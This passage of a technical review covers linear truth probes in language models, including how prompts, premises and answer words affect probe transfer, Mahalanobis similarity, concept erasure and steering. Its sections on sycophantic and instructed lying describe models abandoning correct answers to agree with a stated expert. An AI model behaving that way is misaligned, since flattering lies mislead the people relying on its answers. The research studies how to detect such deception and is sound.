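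Much of the low similarity may come from reading a different place in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the question changes how the model encodes the statement. But the place doesn't explain all of it. The prompts with random words or an instruction to read also ended in "Answer:", yet their directions stayed closer to the bare statement's, and they didn't produce the improvement in transfer from arithmetic to facts. The full effect seems to require both a request for a judgment and a place to answer it.

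A better test would be to train probes at two positions in the same instructed prompt, the statement's full stop and the end of "Answer:", and compare both with a probe trained on the bare statement. If the direction differs from the bare statement's only at the end of "Answer:", the instruction has not changed the model's summary of the statement.

Poulis and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma models, unlike the others, the improvement between tasks was clearest for probes that moved from counting to simple city statements, rather than from arithmetic. Every label recorded whether the input was true, and every probe used logistic regression. The experiment varied the prompt but didn't test CCS or attach "Yes" or "No" to any prompt. It shows that asking for a verdict can affect a supervised probe's direction, but not how much of the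 difference between statement probes and CCS comes from asking.

### Separating the judgment from the word that expresses it

A probe that reads a model just before it answers might detect the word the model is about to say instead of its judgment. In Poulis and colleagues' prompts, a model that judges a statement true should also be about to say "Yes" or "True", so the labels can't separate the judgment from the word. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what the answer words meant.

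In their main experiments, Jang and colleagues had models answer questions from four datasets, including MMLU and TriviaQA, and then judge whether their own answers were correct. At three points, they tested how well mass-mean probes detected whether the answer was correct. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the answer, 0.812 after the question asking for a judgment, and 0.818 just before the verdict. AUROC rose in all 14 combinations.

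Asking the model to judge an answer therefore seems to make correctness easier to read from its activations, although the extra tokens also give the model more computation to assess the answer. The question comes after the answer, so it can't have changed the activations at the answer's last token, and the improvement must come from what the model computes afterwards.

Jang and colleagues then tested a probe fitted to the ordinary question on prompts that reversed the usual response. For example, they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, or told the model to write "No" if it was correct. The table gives AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

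| Changed prompt | Original probe | Original probe after correction | Probe trained on the changed prompt | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the answer is incorrect | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Correct answers get "No" | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Correct answers get "False" | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Correct answers get "0" | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

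On the ordinary question, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.815. It worked almost as well as a newly trained probe when the model had to answer with letters or a sentence, so it wasn't just recognizing "Yes". Its performance dropped mainly on prompts that reversed the meaning of an answer, and it did worst where the model followed the reversed instruction. This suggests that the probe had partly learned whether the model was about to affirm or deny.

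The correction works much like removing the fact coordinate in the earlier worked example. If that coordinate instead represents the response the model is preparing, a correct answer gives (1, 2) under the ordinary question and (1, −2) under the negated one. The difference between the two activations, (0, 4), lies along the response coordinate. Removing that coordinate from the probe's direction, (2, 4), leaves (2, 0), which gives the answer the same score under both questions.

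In a real model, Jang and colleagues computed such differences for many inputs and removed the directions that recurred most, typically about eight. Finding these directions requires no truth labels, although training the original probe does. The researchers didn't use the table's four changed prompts in this step. The correction also worked when they used only pairs in which the model expressed the same judgment both times, so changes in the judgment can't explain why it worked.

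The original probe used the last layer, where the response has a strong effect. In the middle layers, probes could already detect the judgment, and the reversals hurt their performance less. CCS on questions has a related problem because Burns and colleagues also used the last layer by default. But their answer words were already in the text, and normalization removed the average difference between them, so Jang and colleagues' result doesn't show that CCS fails in the same way.

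### What comes before the statement

A prompt can also change a probe's output by supplying information. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The text may first state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. It then calls the answer "June" either correct or incorrect. The probes read this last word, so the task is closer to a question with an attached answer than to a bare statement.

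In Llama-2-7b, a mass-mean probe trained on texts without premises still responded to them. It gave answers an average probability of about 0.5 when the text contained no premise, 0.71 when the premises supported the answer and 0.31 when they contradicted it. Training on texts with premises changed the last two averages to 0.86 and 0.16. The probes therefore partly measured whether an answer followed from the text.

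The probes responded even to premises that gave no evidence about the statement. For the probe trained without premises, an unrelated premise moved the probability 79% as much as a relevant one, and a premise made of random characters moved it 68% as much. Training with premises reduced these figures to about 61% and 51%. An instruction could likewise shift a probe's scores just by adding text, so controls such as Poulis and colleagues' random words are necessary.

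In Llama-2-13b, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of asserted premises along the truth direction towards "false". This lowered the probability of answers that followed from the premises by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of answers that the premises contradicted. The model apparently uses this direction, or something close to it, when it draws inferences.

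A premise can influence a model because it is stated in the text or because the model already represents it as true. Schouten and colleagues compared these two influences by labelling the same premise "correct" in one text and "incorrect" in another. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version depended more on this label than the base version did. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more likely to treat claims in its prompt as true, even if it had earlier represented them as false.

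Longer contexts can have larger effects. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a claim as factual at the start of a simulated conversation and as nonfactual by the end, or the reverse. This mostly happens to claims related to the conversation, while representations of generic facts generally stay the same.

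This sensitivity makes it harder to compare probes trained on bare statements with those from the original CCS experiments, in which most questions came with a passage. The CCS probes may learn to detect agreement with the passage, while probes trained on bare statements may learn to detect agreement with facts the model has memorized. Giving both tasks the same passage would remove this difference.

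### When the probe and the model's answer disagree

A model asked for a judgment also produces an output, which may differ from the probe's. *Cognitive Dissonance* compares model and probe outputs on yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and true or false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). The researchers trained logistic regression probes on questions or claims with an answer attached. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

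| Dataset | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe was more accurate than the model's output in every comparison, but seldom because it was confidently right where the output was confidently wrong. Much more often, one of them was uncertain. In some cases, the output was confident in a wrong answer while the probe was uncertain. In others, each did better on a different set of questions, so averaging their probabilities could improve accuracy. On SciQ, averaging raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, higher than either method alone. Only CREAK had a substantial number of cases in which both were confident and only the probe was right, and the probe also made many errors there.

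The CREAK results show that asking a model to judge a statement doesn't guarantee that its output will use the information in its activations. Both models did little better than guessing when they judged whether CREAK's claims were true. The researchers used one prompt for each dataset and think a better one probably exists, especially for CREAK. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL to answer the questions, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 on SciQ, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

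GPT2-XL and GPT-J had no instruction tuning, unlike the models that Poulis et al. and Jang et al. tested. Asking a question may barely change the activations of a model that hasn't learned to respond to requests. The original CCS results come from a mix of models, some trained to answer questions and others only to predict text, so the effect of asking may have varied among them too. Running the prompts from Poulis et al. on the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would show how much of the effect depends on instruction tuning.

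## Whether failed transfer shows that the representations are separate

Much of the case for separate representations rests on the inference that if a probe trained on one task fails on another, the model must represent truth differently in the two. Azizian and colleagues, for example, concluded from failed transfer and dissimilar probe directions that a model's geometries of truth are "irreconcilable". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that this doesn't follow, because a probe can also fail when a shared direction exists but training didn't find it. It proposes that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of text usually finds a mixture of them.

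An invented example shows how such a mixture can fail. Each activation has two coordinates. The shared coordinate is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones in both task A and task B. The task coordinate is 3 for true texts and −3 for false ones in task A, but in task B it is unrelated to truth and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A mass-mean probe trained on task A has the direction (2, 6), so it weights the task coordinate three times as heavily as the shared one. Because the task coordinate is noise in task B, the probe's AUROC there is only about 0.56. Yet a probe that used only the shared coordinate would separate true from false perfectly in both tasks.

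Good transfer can also be misleading. If the task coordinate were always 0 in task B, the same probe would transfer perfectly, even though most of its weight is on a feature that only task A has.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

To test the proposal, the researchers built datasets for five kinds of truth.

| Kind | Example of a true or acceptable item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
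| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims for each kind except the ethical one, then turned them into 600 false ones. Each claim appears as a model's reply to a request for a fact. The ethical data consist of 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an earlier dataset, each followed by the reply "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong."

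They also built two datasets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions from MMLU and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with a biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model gives up its original answer for the expert's. In the honest replies, the expert prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

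The other dataset, expectation-inverted lying, puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the true statements as lies.

In one experiment, logistic regression probes were trained on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best individual probe.

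The good transfer among the five kinds of truth may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and the type of probe that gave the best transfer. Gemini also made some of the false claims by adding "not" to true ones, so a probe could treat "not" as a sign of falsehood.

The result on expectation-inverted lying is harder to interpret because the dataset's labels reverse literal truth. A probe that detected only literal truth would rank nearly every item backwards and have an AUROC near 0, but the observed AUROC was 0.55. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.28, as expected if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. The joint probe can't be measuring literal truth alone either, since the same true sentence counts as honest in one dataset and as a lie in another. It must track something closer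 to honesty or combine several features.

Joint training is also limited as evidence of a shared representation, because the researchers tested the joint probe on new examples from the same datasets it was trained on. Suppose that activations are (*t*, 0) in task A and (0, *t*) in task B, where *t* is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. A probe with the direction (1, 1) classifies every text correctly in both tasks, although the tasks represent truth along separate directions. Azizian and colleagues' result suggests this rival explanation, since joint training worked about as well for them as adding up separate probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also suggests that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones.

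Testing a joint probe on a task left out of its training data helps to separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues did this and found an accuracy of about 70%. This suggests that tasks share something, but it is well below what joint probes achieve on the tasks they were trained on.

None of these datasets consists of yes/no questions. The ethical one comes closest, because a short verdict follows a description, and whether the verdict should include "not" depends on the action. Its successful transfer to and from factual claims is some evidence for the shared view. But the verdict is a full sentence, and the probes average over the whole sentence instead of using a single answer word.

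### The effect of further training on transfer

Whether a probe transfers to sycophantic lying also depends on how developers trained the model. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had learned only to predict text, probes trained on true and false claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat models built from them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B.

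The claims and the questions require much the same knowledge in both versions, so a difference in skills can't explain the drop. The researchers think that further training makes the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. In the Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how they fit the probe.

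### Measuring similarity by the scores that probes give

Researchers often cite a low cosine similarity between probes as evidence that the directions are separate. Cosine similarity treats every number in the activation as equally important, so it can be a poor guide to transfer. In the invented example, the probe trained on task A points along (1, 3) and the ideal probe for task B points along (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.32. That value is the same whether the task coordinate is noisy in task B, which makes transfer nearly fail, or always 0, which makes transfer perfect.

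*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore uses Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the target data vary along it. For probes with directions *u* and *v*, it is

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations in the target dataset, true and false together. The top of the fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is simply the correlation between the scores they give to the same texts. In the invented example, it is 0.11 when the task coordinate is noisy and 1 when that coordinate is always 0.

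The difference matters in real models because activations vary mostly along a few directions, in this case fewer than 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same scores. Across pairs of datasets, covariance-weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC after transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, although cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of datasets.

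Three of the same researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why the relationship is so close. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false texts, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If there are equally many true and false texts and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, then

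AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the two groups widely, the weighted similarity to that probe is approximately s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise steeply at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

| *s* | Weighted similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
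| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Ying and colleagues then tested the relationship on other models and subjects. The table shows R² for a straight line predicting AUROC from each measure.

| Data | Model | Weighted similarity | Ordinary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |
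| Writer's or subject's gender | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Standard language tasks | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The last row is the most relevant to CCS because its datasets include BoolQ, RTE, film reviews and four others that Burns and colleagues had used. On these tasks, ordinary cosine similarity barely predicts whether a probe will transfer. Azizian and colleagues used this measure, and so did Poulis and colleagues when they compared directions found with and without an instruction. Its weakness as a predictor may explain why some of Poulis and colleagues' probes transferred even though the directions were nearly perpendicular.

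Despite its high R², the weighted measure has limited use, because computing it requires a probe trained on labeled target data and, by the proof, it nearly restates the AUROC. A low value confirms that the probe being tested doesn't work on the target task, but another direction might still work on both tasks. The measure is also less reliable for mass-mean probes, where R² fell to 0.79, and when one label is much more common than the other.

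### Removing directions from the activations

A more direct way to look for general and specific directions is to remove some of them and see what remains. If *v* is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, replacing each activation *h* with

h − (v·h)v

sets the score along *v* to zero for every text. A new probe then has to use something else. The researchers behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* began with probes trained on all the datasets together, removing each probe's direction before training the next. The first of these general directions classified between 85% (logical claims) and 100% (a test involving insider trading) of each dataset correctly, and the next four also did well across datasets.

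They then removed directions that smaller groups of datasets shared, and trained probes on one dataset at a time. Each probe remained accurate on its own dataset but mostly fell close to chance on the others, so it had found a direction specific to one kind of truth or lying. Ordinary training wouldn't have revealed these directions, because a probe trained on one dataset normally mixes them with more general ones.

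The five general directions are not necessarily five separate representations. Each new probe may use the part of the same signal that the previous probe left, as with repeated CCS training. Each general direction could also be a sum of specific directions, as in the example of two tasks that share nothing.

In a related experiment, the researchers used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to remove everything a linear probe could use to tell true from false in one of the five kinds of truth. They then trained new probes on the altered activations. As LEACE guarantees, no linear probe could detect truth in the erased kind, but probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect on their own data. If all five kinds relied only on a single shared direction, erasing it for one would have erased it for all. So even kinds of truth with excellent transfer between them have some features of their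 own.

The new probes also transferred to some of the remaining kinds but not others, which suggests that some features are shared by only a few kinds. The researchers fitted a model of this overlap and found that features shared by three to six datasets played the largest role. That estimate depends on their assumption that a probe's performance is roughly the sum of the features it shares with the target.

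### Whether the model uses these directions

To test whether truth directions affect the model's answers, the researchers added them at layer 15 of Llama-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They compared each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which made the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which made the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The effects were largest where the model already gave the right answer a much higher probability, and they mostly changed the gap between the two answers without changing which was more likely.

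The test consisted entirely of factual questions, which favors directions trained on facts. The general direction also came partly from data on sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model uses specific directions but not the general one.

The negative result may also reflect the choice of probe, since Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression probes had weak effects in LLaMA-2-13B despite their accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions of the form

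w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ,

where θ is the mean difference between true and false texts, Σ is the covariance within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the corrected mass-mean probe, and a very large one gives the plain mean difference. In three models, the direction that best detected true answers to TruthfulQA questions shifted the model's preference towards those answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker had adjusted the strength of each change so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

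The general direction in the earlier experiment came from a probe trained to detect truth. A direction computed from mean differences might have had a larger effect, or the opposite effect. So the steering experiment does not show whether the model uses the shared information when it answers. Joint training shows at most that a linear probe can read that information.

### Checking that transfer doesn't come from wording

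The wording-only baseline from *How High Is 0.6?* can show whether a successful transfer comes from the text alone. It represents each statement by its single words, pairs of adjacent words and short strings of letters.

On Marks and Tegmark's data, this baseline classified 99% of unseen "larger than" statements and 97% of unseen "smaller than" statements correctly, because the wording of the numbers gives the answer away. High accuracy within either dataset therefore says little about the model. But when the study trained the baseline on both and tested it on Spanish vocabulary, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 97% for the probes. If we set the ceiling at 100%, the probes closed

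(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94%

of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

The baseline can also help explain why transfer fails. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two transfers in which every probe and baseline learned from statements of only one form.

| Training and test statements | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative to negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
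| "Larger than" to "smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

A classifier that has memorized which names go together labels true negated statements false and false ones true, as do the probes that learned association. The 70B probe did about as badly as this baseline, so it may have failed because the wrong cue was enough to fit its training data. Its failure doesn't show that the model has no direction that works for both forms.

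The same check would be useful for the five kinds of truth, where some of the false claims contain "not". A classifier given only the wording of the claims, trained on one kind and tested on another, would show how much of the transfer this cue can explain.

### A fair test between statements and yes/no questions

These results suggest a test of whether statements and yes/no questions share a truth direction. The test would use one list of facts, with each fact written in both forms. Paris, for example, would give four statements (affirmative or negated, naming France or Australia) and four questions with answers (about France or Australia, answered "Yes" or "No"). Half of each group is true, and "Yes" is correct as often as "No", so neither polarity nor the answer word predicts the label.

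Using the same facts could let a probe memorize which names go together, so the test cities should not appear in training. The researcher should also report the results for "Yes" and "No" separately so that readers can see any reversal.

Both probes should read the same layer and the same kind of token. Adding a full stop after "Yes" or "No" lets both probes read a full stop. The comparison should cover every layer, since a model may finish processing the truth of a statement at an earlier layer than the truth of an answer. Neither the statements nor the questions should come with an extra instruction or passage.

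The researcher would then train one probe on statements, one on questions and one on both, using labels and the same fitting method for all three. They would need to compare each transfer score with its ceiling and its wording-only baseline. To tell a shared direction from a sum of two separate ones, they would also need to test the joint probe on a form it wasn't trained on, such as a multiple-choice question about the same kind of fact.

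If the statement probe and the question probe each do well on their own task, the results could be read as follows.

| Statement probe on questions | Joint probe on both forms | Joint probe on a new form | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | A shared direction that statements alone can reveal |
| Poor | Good | Good | A shared direction that the statement probe missed |
| Poor | Good | Poor | Separate directions that the joint probe combines |
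| Poor | Poor | Poor | Conflicting directions that no single linear probe can combine |

A poor result on one new form could also mean that the model hasn't yet computed the answer at that layer, so the test needs a ceiling for the new form too. Testing several new forms would be better than testing one, because a single form, such as multiple-choice questions, may resemble yes/no questions more than statements.
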